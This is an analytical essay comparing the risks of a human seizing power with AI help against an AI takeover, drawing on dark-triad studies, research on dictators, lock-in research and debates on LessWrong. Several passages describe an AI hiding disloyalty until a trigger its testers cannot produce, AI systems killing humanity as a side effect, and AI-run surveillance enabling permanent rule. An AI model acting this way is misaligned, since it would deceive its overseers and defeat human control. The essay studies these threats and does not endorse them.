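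The dark triad consists of narcissism (self-importance and a craving for admiration), Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse). Politicians rarely agree to take personality tests, so researchers usually ask other people to rate them. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 candidates in 81 elections. They picked out 14 whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte, and compared them with everyone else. The scale runs from 0 to 4:

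| Trait | 14 strongmen | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

Nai and Toros report that strongmen differ from all other candidates by 0.67 standard deviations on psychopathy, 0.58 on narcissism and 0.51 on Machiavellianism. These figures match a formula that assumes the two groups are the same size, but one is ten times as large as the other. Correcting for this gives gaps of about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.2 means the average strongman scores higher on psychopathy than almost nine in ten of the other candidates.

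The ratings are a weak measure of personality. About six scholars rated each candidate, using two questions per trait, and a scholar who knows that a leader threatens his opponents will probably rate him as callous whatever he is like in private. The scholars leaned slightly to the left and all the strongmen are on the right, which may partly explain why the gaps shrink when the strongmen are compared with other right-wing candidates. All 14 strongmen also came to power through elections, so people who would stage a coup could well be worse. Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 for narcissism, so a high score on one trait doesn't make someone a tyrant.

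Later research has the same weakness. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians, 80% of which relied wholly or partly on ratings by other people. Half of the 40 studies were about the United States. The traits were associated with success in some settings and failure in others.

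We can also ask how common these traits are among people in general and whether they help people rise to power. *What is malevolence?* cites a review of 16 samples that put the rate of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults, but 12.9% in groups such as managers and executives. A stricter test, which relies heavily on criminal behaviour, gives a rate of 1.2% for adults in general. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a 1-to-5 scale measuring what the dark traits have in common. According to the essay, reckless psychopaths would probably ruin their own careers, so those who reach the top would mostly be patient and good at hiding their psychopathy.

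*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people high in narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering) have done enormous harm once in power. Stalin and Mao gave detailed instructions for torture. Hitler had the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Ideology can't fully explain the harm Stalin did, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared his ideology and did far less. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who ruled comparatively well, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Atatürk.

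Althaus and Baumann add substantial caveats to the link between malevolent leaders and great harm. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, which would make the link seem stronger than it is. Violent and lawless times favour people willing to betray and murder, and would be terrible under almost any leader. Althaus and Baumann also think it plausible that extremist ideologies have mattered much more than individual personalities.

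This evidence supports Davidson's premise that a human who seized power would probably be worse than the average person. It can't show how much worse, because most of the studies compare politicians with other politicians and measure their reputations.

### What power does to people

Althaus and Baumann also accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite two papers. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that earned them more but left the group with less in total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom in dividing the money. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Honest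 people started out less corrupt than others, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The other paper, *Power corrupts, but control does not* (2018), by Cislak and colleagues, separates influence over other people from control over one's own life, two things that usually come with a high position. People who felt they had a lot of influence over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while people who felt in control of their own lives tended to be less so. An absolute ruler would have as much of both as anyone could, so we can't tell from these results which way he would change.

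There are other reasons to doubt that such findings would carry over. In the money experiments, leaders could only get richer by taking from their followers, whereas someone who owned the solar system would gain nothing by taking another person's money. The sums were also small, and the power lasted only as long as the experiment. In the dictator game, people still give money to a stranger who can't object. This is some evidence that such power doesn't eliminate generosity, but those players had no time to get used to having it.

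### Would safety make a ruler kinder?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, believes that the old saying about power gets the psychology backwards. In 2026 he debated the question on LessWrong with a user posting as cousin_it. They revised their statements in private about ten times over a month, so that each could answer the other's best points, and still disagreed at the end. (Their wider dispute was about whether to spread access to powerful AI instead.)

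Herd argues that rulers have mostly been cruel for practical reasons, which fall under three headings:

- **Fear.** A king who lost his throne could expect his enemies to kill him and perhaps torture his family. No ruler in history has been safe from this, and the struggle to stay in power makes people worse.
- **Scarcity.** Russian nobles could have made their serfs' lives much better, but it would have cost them money. Herd thinks that most were selfish and few were sadistic, although he says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.
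- **Bad information.** Under Khrushchev, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years afterwards. Herd estimates that famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as deliberate malice.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear. He could make everyone on Earth richer than a king while giving up almost nothing himself, and the superintelligence would tell him what was really happening. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so their goodwill would decide how they ruled once they had no practical reason to be cruel. He also thinks secure power "probably purifies", and expects such rulers to improve over the decades because they could listen to criticism without feeling threatened by it.

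Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from one powerful person's rule at 90–99%. The remaining 1–10% mostly accounts for people who would not improve however safe they were, such as sadists, who would become more thoroughly sadistic as they became more consistent. Herd says he has spent limited time on the question and found almost no careful work on it by anyone else, so the percentages are best read as his impression of the argument.

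Some of the worst cruelty doesn't fit his three headings. Fear may explain why Hitler had the plotters killed, but not why he kept watching the film. Herd would count Hitler among the exceptions, so the estimate depends on how common such people are among those who might gain control. Herd thinks that people who wish harm to most others are under 1% of humanity, but that they are overrepresented among the powerful. *What is malevolence?* reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in which almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. That is much higher than 1%, but someone can want a few enemies to suffer and still wish everyone else well. How such a ruler treated his subjects would depend a lot on whom he counted as an enemy.

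### Leopold's other subjects

Cousin_it's main example is Leopold II, who ruled the Congo while he was king of Belgium. The same man was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, and cousin_it thinks this was because he had far more power over the Congolese.

Herd's explanation is that Leopold wanted rubber. Both explanations fit the case, since Leopold had more power over the Congolese and more to gain by mistreating them. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case of a ruler who had total power over people and wanted nothing from them.

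Cousin_it offers the dispossession of Native Americans as a closer case. The early United States didn't need their labour, but still treated them badly. Herd replies that the settlers wanted their land, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence could get all the resources he wanted without hurting anyone. Cousin_it then imagines a ruler so rich that he can easily spare territory for whichever creatures he likes best, and asks why he would choose us. The ruler could design new beings with none of our faults, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

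Herd is right that rulers would no longer need to exploit anyone. But a ruler at least had a reason to keep useful people alive, and he would lose that reason along with his reasons for cruelty. Herd finds it reassuring that powerful people usually look after their children and pets, but people choose their pets and breed them to suit themselves.

A well-meaning ruler could also do a lot of damage. If he had religious or strong political beliefs, nobody could stop him from imposing them. Cousin_it mentions conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet attempt to create a new kind of human being. *What is malevolence?* adds that dark traits can coexist with sincere ideals. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, and Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons.

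### Would he want an honest adviser?

Herd's argument is much weaker if the ruler can make his AI flatter him. Herd acknowledges that today's models flatter their users a great deal, but he expects superintelligent ones to do so only on request, since an AI that couldn't tell truth from wishful thinking wouldn't be very capable. The ruler would have to order the AI to flatter him and would remember having done so, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice themselves doing it. Herd also thinks deliberate self-deception is a kind of weakness that wouldn't appeal to someone bold enough to take over the world.

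Cousin_it expects the ruler to make that request at the outset. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he sees the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that they will want the same from AI. But that dispute was about whether an AI could refuse tasks, and an AI that never refuses an order could still warn that the order is a mistake, as generals often do. The greater danger is that the ruler would tire of the warnings. Narcissists often believe their own stories about themselves, so a narcissistic ruler might ask for more "balanced" advice and think he was correcting a fault in the AI.

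Herd concedes that leaders surround themselves with flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful subjects, and that they may tell their AI to be sycophantic too. He thinks these habits could keep a ruler's views fairly fixed in the short term, but centuries of safety would probably loosen them.

Another reader objected that many people are already physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might reshape a whole culture to keep his subjects' good opinion. Herd agreed this was a concern, but thought the simplest way to be popular was to give people what they wanted. The ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him. Herd thought this need not be very harmful in itself, though anyone who thinks people should be free to form their own opinions will disagree.

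### The three-year-old

A critic in the same discussion asked readers to imagine that the ruler is three years old. The child gets whatever he asks for, and he faces difficulty or matures mentally only if he asks to. He would be very unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and how he turned out would depend on his whims. The critic saw no strong reason to expect an adult ruler to turn out better.

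The comparison is unfair in one way, because most adults already care about other people and know something about consequences. But it challenges Herd's assumption that comfort makes people grow. According to the critic, moral progress usually comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings that people wouldn't have chosen. Discontented people try entertainment and shopping first, and turn to self-improvement only when these distractions stop working, but a superintelligence could supply ones that never do.

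Herd replied that the ruler doesn't have to improve. If he cares about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he only has to tell his AI to make their lives better, in as much or as little detail as he likes.

That may be enough to give people decent lives, but Herd also hopes for a substantial chance of a near-ideal future, which does require the ruler to grow. The critic pointed out that even with unlimited time, he might never ask for wisdom, because he might first ask for something that stops him from ever wanting it. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that he asks his AI to help him become wiser, and a 4% chance that he asks it to end his curiosity for good, perhaps by making him perfectly content. Whichever request he makes first settles the matter. He then has only about a 20% chance (1 ÷ 5) of ever becoming wiser, however long he lives.

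The critic also noted that much would depend on the AI adviser. An AI that tended to point out inconsistencies might lead the ruler towards one philosophy, while another could truthfully tell him that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist. So even in a human takeover with an obedient AI, the way the AI talked to the ruler could shape the long-run future.

### How good is "good"?

Herd's 90–99% seems to contradict MacAskill's view that, if we survive, the expected value of the future is only 5–10% of what it could be. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Herd calls a future good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would broadly approve of it, while MacAskill compares it with the best feasible future.

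Suppose a ruler devotes 1% of the reachable universe to making people happy and fills the rest with monuments to himself. Herd could reasonably call this a success, because the ruler's subjects could be far better off than anyone alive today, but it might score only about 1% on MacAskill's scale.

Herd expects rulers to be more generous than that, since giving would cost them so little. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, examine a version of this argument, in which people soon run out of things to buy for themselves and so should spend a growing share on others as they get richer. Billionaires' giving doesn't provide much support for it. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income.

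Some selfish desires have no natural limit, which weakens a reply Herd could make, that a ruler would relax without the rivals today's billionaires still have. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, live in a million blissful copies, or build more and more shrines to himself. Even the ruler of the universe would then face scarcity, because a galaxy full of shrines isn't available for anything else. Cousin_it makes a similar point about ordinary people. Rich societies could easily prevent much of their homelessness and don't, which he takes as an upper limit on how good people are by nature.

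### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Herd's more ambitious hope rests on *reflection*, which means revising one's values in the light of more facts, argument and time. He expects it to lead most people to roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", a concern for everyone's freedom and wellbeing, with a generous allowance for their own pet projects. If he is right, it doesn't much matter which decent person takes over. MacAskill writes in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that he is surprised by how many people hold a similar view, and so think that even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of creating a near-best future.

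Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. They compare it to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whatever direction each takes, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today mostly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could break down once technology let people pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure might want to create beings in permanent bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who cares about satisfying desires would consider a waste.

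Superintelligent advice would correct a ruler's mistakes about facts and logic, but it might not settle what to do when two people who have the same facts and consistent views still want different things. The ruler would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

A ruler might not act on the conclusions of moral reflection anyway. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after thousands of years of thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Even a willing ruler might be unable to follow the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy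 to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

Their argument applies whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may strike most people as alien, and a ruler who learned them might not care. If they don't, different people have little reason to arrive at exactly the same values. Even two people who both came to believe in maximising pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was the most pleasurable.

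This is a strong objection to the idea that almost any reflective ruler would create a near-best future. It is much weaker against Herd's claim that most rulers would treat people decently, because that requires only ordinary kindness. The objection also relies on the premise that few possible futures are close to the best. Someone with easily satisfied standards can accept everything Moorhouse and MacAskill say about reflection and still be fairly content with Herd's ruler.

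The comparison with an AI ruler depends on what makes values converge, if anything does. If every intelligent being that thinks for long enough reaches the same moral conclusions and acts on them, an AI would too, and the two takeovers might end up much alike. If only beings that start with human instincts converge, the human ruler has a large advantage. If nothing converges, the comparison depends on how good each ruler's values are to begin with, and the evidence about character and training is uncertain.

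### Nobody left to bargain with

People whose values don't converge can still make deals. MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve nature on Earth and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth and the utilitarians could have the distant galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, a small minority who cared about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, if the others didn't have to give up much to do so.

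Such deals require the minority to own something or have a vote. Suppose one person in a thousand would, after reflection, use resources in the best possible way. In a world of eight billion, that is eight million people with something to trade. A randomly chosen committee of ten has only about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, and a randomly chosen single ruler has a 0.1% chance of being one. The dark triad evidence suggests that people who seize power are probably less likely than a random person to qualify. Herd also prefers a small group to a single ruler, though mainly because averaging several people's wishes would dilute those of anyone truly horrible.

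A ruler could still listen to minorities and give them what they asked for, but they would have to petition him, and he would gain nothing by agreeing.

A group that can bargain with others can also threaten to create something they would hate unless they give in. On many moral views, the future could lose most of its value even if only a small share of such threats were carried out. A ruler with no rivals would avoid this danger because nobody could threaten him. Someone who thinks threats would be common and hard to prevent will therefore see one-person rule as less of a loss.

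The loss of bargaining is a reason to prevent a human takeover, but a weak reason to consider it worse than an AI takeover, because a single AI that seized power would also leave humanity with nothing to trade. A takeover by many AIs with different values would be an exception, since they might bargain with each other even if they ignored us.

### Would a tyrant's malice stay local?

A cruel ruler might harm only the people near him. Revenge requires an enemy, domination requires someone to dominate, and admiration is worth more from people whose opinion one cares about. A tyrant with these motives might make life on Earth miserable but take no interest in galaxies he will never visit. If he let others settle those galaxies as they liked, his rule would be terrible for the people near him, but most of the future's value, measured across the whole universe, might survive.

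That last condition is doubtful. A region he ignored would stay empty and worthless without settlers, and a man who had just taken control of the world might see independent settlers as future rivals. He could send obedient AI instead, but it would carry out his orders as faithfully a million light years away as it would nearby, unlike the distant governors past tyrants relied on, who could be lazy or merciful.

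His other motives might not be local. An ideology that requires punishing unbelievers applies wherever there are unbelievers, and a narcissist who wants monuments may want them everywhere. *What is malevolence?* leaves open whether a powerful sadist would want to cause suffering that he could never observe. It cites experiments suggesting that the mere appearance of suffering doesn't satisfy sadists. Actors or simulations that felt nothing wouldn't keep such a tyrant happy, but he wouldn't necessarily seek victims in other galaxies.

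## Could either takeover be undone?

A ruler's character matters for as long as the ruler holds power. If a tyrant falls after thirty years, the survivors can free his prisoners and start again. But the values of a tyrant who never falls, or of a ruling AI that nobody can ever switch off, would shape the whole future.

### A century or forever

An invented example shows how much duration matters. Suppose civilisation could last a million years, with each year worth the same. A tyranny that makes one century worthless destroys 0.01% of the total value. A milder regime that destroys only a tenth of each year's value but never ends destroys 10% of the total, a thousand times as much. Even a 1% chance that the tyranny becomes permanent adds an expected loss of about 1%, a hundred times the loss from the century itself.

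How long each takeover would last can also change which one is worse. Suppose permanent rule by a human would waste 90% of the future's value, and permanent rule by an AI would waste 70%. If the AI's rule has a 95% chance of being permanent and the human's has a 60% chance, the expected losses are 66.5% for the AI and 54% for the human, so the AI takeover is worse. In that case, the human takeover would be worse only if its chance of being permanent rose above about 74%.

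These figures leave out the harm done by a temporary regime and are based on a complete recovery afterwards, which is optimistic, since another tyranny may follow the first. They also give weight to the far future. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a century of tyranny is nearly as bad as a permanent one.

### How dictators have lost power

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* traces how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. Svolik left out natural deaths and constitutional handovers such as elections, and could establish what happened in 303 of the remaining cases. The last column describes how advanced AI could affect each way of losing office.

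| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% | Loyal AI replaces the officers and officials |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Machines don't refuse to fire on a crowd |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | The regime no longer needs its people's work |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | AI guards watch everyone who comes near |
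| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | A ruler of the whole world has no foreign enemies |

Insiders matter even more than the table suggests, because uprisings often succeed only when insiders stop defending the ruler. In Romania in 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. Protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. A ruler with obedient machines for soldiers would have no human insiders to fear and could ignore a crowd of any size.

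Some dictators have come close to this position without AI. Svolik calls them established autocrats, rulers with so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years. Of these leaders, 31% died in office, while revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office, rising to 50% for those aged 65 or over. This older group ruled for an average of 36 years.

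Revolts are the exception to this trend. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, the share of autocrats removed by revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, while coups became much rarer. But a successful revolt also depends on soldiers who might refuse an order.

An autocratic regime usually survives its ruler's death. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority) reports that after 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes, the regime was still in power five years later in 76% of cases, compared with 32% after other kinds of exit. Even highly personal dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, collapsed on the leader's death only 22% of the time. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) warn that treating a change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

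A regime's values can still change when a new leader takes over. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The figure is presumably small because most dictators would soon have lost power in some other way. If AI prevented that, ageing would be almost the only limit left on a dictator's rule, and abolishing it would matter far more.

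All of this depends on the AI staying obedient, since it would be the one insider left.

### A recipe for permanent rule

*Lock-in* means that some values or rulers can no longer be displaced for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make lock-in possible for a wide range of values, even without superintelligence. An institution could use the same methods to preserve a tyrant's whims or a democracy's constitution.

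The institution must first record what its founders want, in enough detail to settle questions they never considered. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. A digital copy of a founder's brain could answer such questions long after he died, and so could an AI that had spent years asking him about difficult cases.

Next, the record has to survive copying. Computers store information as separate digits, so they can keep several copies and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a digit had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven would be wrong about once in two billion times. An earthquake or a meteor can damage every copy in a building at once, so the institution also needs copies on other continents and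 eventually on other planets.

Keeping AIs loyal to the record is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and what they learn might change their values. For an important decision, the institution could restart several unaltered copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their answers. It could regularly reset the AIs that do everyday work to a tested state, and have them supervised by AIs that had learned less and so had less chance to drift. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would be examining them.

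Finally, the institution must defeat anyone who wants to end it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power. It could then assign a loyal AI to watch each person, which would take only a small part of its resources. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour, and computing has become much cheaper every decade since the industry began. The institution might not need to watch everyone so closely if it could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten us. The dust from a large asteroid impact could kill the crops that people eat, but AIs could keep running on nuclear power.

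Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth if it accepted complete stagnation. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These judgements are about feasibility and give little indication of whether anyone would build such a society.

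### Rulers who never die

MacAskill describes further ways to make power last in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Medicine might abolish ageing, or a ruler might upload his mind to a computer. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design new people and AIs to support him, and he wouldn't need to spy on them because none would want to rebel. He could also edit his own mind, as a religious zealot might to make himself incapable of doubt.

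The government of Stalin copies may be less stable than it looks. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person might fight over whose happiness came first. Copies of Stalin seem especially likely to fight, because he saw rivals everywhere.

Settling space could preserve a distribution of power even without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches one first may keep it forever. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Someone who already ruled the Earth could use such craft to spread their regime so widely that no local disaster or rebellion could end it.

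A ruler can achieve all this in stages. If he is secure for ten years, he can use them to make himself secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in the first decade, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. He then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per decade, he would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries.

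In the first case, the ruler faces more than half of the total risk in the first decade. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that permanent institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, so people may have some time to reverse a takeover. After that, their chances could shrink quickly.

### Could it really work?

Nobody has built anything like this, and many past attempts at permanence have failed. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted twelve years. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that past upheaval doesn't rule out future stability, but we don't know whether history has any stable state to settle into.

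The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the AIs would stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. A disloyal AI might also behave well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The institution could supervise an AI whenever the AI encountered something unprecedented, or inspect its internal workings for disloyal plans. But it is uncertain how well anyone will understand the workings of future AI, and over a million years even a rare failure could happen many times.

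Stagnation would reduce the danger, since AIs that never encounter anything new have little reason to change. But a regime that stopped developing technology too early could never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. A ruler who wants to expand to other galaxies has to accept more change, and more ways to lose control, than one content with one planet.

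Moral argument could undermine lock-in too. If reflection leads every mind to much the same values, only institutions that forbid reflection could preserve different values. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would forbid it, but a dictator who suspected that philosophy would turn his AIs against him would have a strong reason to.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several undying rulers with conflicting values competed. They might fight forever, or natural selection might keep changing them. In a divided world, this is a good objection to lock-in, unless defence is so easy that nobody can take anything from anyone else. It is weaker after a complete takeover, which leaves only one ruler. Even then, colonies too far apart to communicate could develop in different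 directions, and they would need rules, fixed in advance, for settling disputes if they met. Aliens are another risk, because they could already be stronger than the ruler's forces at first contact.

### How the two rulers compare

Finnveden and colleagues leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their requirements can still be applied to both cases:

| Requirement | Human ruler | AI ruler |
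|---|---|---|
| Detailed record of values | Needs a brain scan or an AI trained to imitate him | Already exists as software |
| Exact copies | Needs to upload his mind, and the copies may quarrel | Can copy itself from the start, though copies with selfish goals may quarrel |
| Loyal helpers | Needs AI that remains obedient | Can use copies of itself, but must align any smarter successor |
| Long life | Has one ageing body until technology changes that | Can run in many places at once |
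| Control of rivals | Needs AI to watch people and other AIs | Needs the same |

The AI starts with an advantage over human rulers in keeping records, copying itself and surviving. But it may not know how to align a more capable successor, since its makers evidently failed to align it. It could avoid this problem by never improving itself, but then it would have to stop anyone else from building a more capable AI.

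A human ruler with obedient AI has already overcome that difficulty, at least for the systems that brought him to power. He also has time to catch up in other ways if his AI keeps him alive. The AI ruler's advantage is therefore largest at the beginning and shrinks as the human gains access to the same technology.

### Is a human easier to remove?

A commenter on Forethought's note listed some benefits of a human dictator over a paperclip-maximising AI, or "Stalin over Clippy". A human ruler has to sleep and wants other people's love and approval. He has a single body that can be harmed, which gives him a reason to cooperate. Eventually he dies, and his children may turn out kinder than he was. Someone replied that a person who controlled powerful AI might not need sleep, and might become immortal and almost impossible to assassinate.

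That reply is convincing for a ruler who has had time to develop the technology. A 75-year-old who seized power might die first. But the technology could come soon if AI greatly accelerated medical research, and he would presumably have his AI work on keeping him alive early on. Even if he died, his heirs might inherit his title and his army.

Davidson told AXRP that he finds it easy to imagine coup leaders who "just hang onto control" for a very long time. One reason to expect this, according to MacAskill, is that superintelligent advisers could tell a ruler exactly how to pursue his aims for as long as he likes. The prospect of a much longer life would also give him more to lose by stepping down. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reconsider his values, so a dictatorship wouldn't settle the future immediately, but it would make a permanent dictatorship more likely.

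Other commenters argued about whether a human ruler would keep people around. One thought that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, comes from other people, including love and fear. The same commenter said that the world might still recover as long as people survive, whereas extinction surely can't be undone. Another thought that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, which would give an uncaring dictator a motive to replace everyone. The first commenter guessed that most people would still prefer human company.

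If that guess is right, a human takeover is more likely to leave someone alive who could rebuild a free society. But survival doesn't give people the power to remove a ruler, and the ruler might redesign them so that they no longer wanted to. An AI that spared humanity would leave the same hope of rebuilding, at least if it didn't alter human nature. So the advantage of human rule depends heavily on how often AI takeovers end in extinction.

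### Would a human ruler bind himself?

A ruler could hold power permanently without making his values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goal its founder couldn't later change. A ruler might instead bind everyone else while keeping the right to change his own mind, in which case only his own decisions could undo his regime.

Society would still be locked in, in an important sense, if its ruler could change it but never did. MacAskill stresses that this may happen. Even if the ruler kept the ability to change society for a million years, it would do little for his subjects if he never used it.

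Some rulers might go further and deliberately make their own values permanent. A political extremist might make his loyalty to his party irrevocable to prove how deep it was, and another ruler might fix his ideals for fear that his future self would betray them. Either could secure his position first, think for a few centuries, and fix his values gradually as he became more certain of them.

He might also stop changing without ever choosing to. Finnveden and colleagues list several causes of change in people's values: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An immortal ruler with everything he needs and nobody to answer to would be left mainly with information and arguments, and he could avoid those he disliked. (Whether the changes he did allow would improve him is a separate matter.)

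Over a long enough period, even an unlikely decision becomes probable. If the ruler had a 1% chance each century of locking in his values permanently, the chance that he would do so within 10,000 years would be 63%. But he could also transfer power irreversibly to a well-protected democracy, so the odds of lock-in depend on which decision he is more likely to make first.

### Would an AI keep its first goals?

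An AI that wanted to protect its goals would have better tools than a person. It could save a copy of itself on the day it took over, then ask the copy to judge every later change. But this works best if the AI knows what its goals are. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb that aren't clearly separate from the rest of our thinking. If an AI's values are similar, it may be unable to learn about the world without altering them.

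An AI's goals could also change if its concepts changed. For example, an AI that began with a simple idea of a person might later have to decide whether a digital copy of someone counts as a person. Finnveden and colleagues consider this kind of change especially difficult to handle. Two identical copies of the AI might reach different answers if they learned the relevant facts in different orders.

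Not every AI would want to preserve the goals it started with. One that came out of training with conflicting drives would first have to decide which to keep, so its values could change a good deal between the takeover and any lock-in. Outsiders couldn't be sure how they would change. The AI might become kinder if it cared about good arguments, or it might lose whatever concern for people it had.

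Neither kind of change would automatically return power to humanity. People would regain it only if the AI broke down, lost to a rival that favoured them, or decided to hand it back. An AI that had taken power for good reasons might be the most willing to hand it back, but if it sincerely believed in its own values, it might consider stepping aside reckless because a worse ruler could take over. MacAskill expects this argument to appeal to human rulers as well.

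## Which takeover is likelier to end in extinction or mass suffering?

If a takeover killed everyone, it wouldn't matter how long the ruler lasted, and suffering on a vast scale might be worse than extinction. The takeover likelier to cause extinction may not be the one likelier to cause mass suffering, because the two have different causes. A ruler could wipe people out through indifference, but the worst suffering would probably come from a ruler with terrible intentions toward them.

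### Death as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the strongest case that an AI takeover would kill everyone, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Lawfare explains their argument, evolution favoured creatures that survive and reproduce, but it produced people who crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange goals that have little to do with helping anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

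On the book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* describes how this could happen. An AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the Earth into space probes. It might also build a Dyson sphere, an array of solar collectors around the Sun, which would leave too little sunlight for plants. *But why would the AI kill us* adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first would have a reason to get rid of them.

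Such an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing us. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and eight billion people need only about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that giving up little by doing something isn't a reason to do it. Most people could afford to keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, but they don't. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. The Earth's share of sunlight is equivalent to $77.18 of his fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it.

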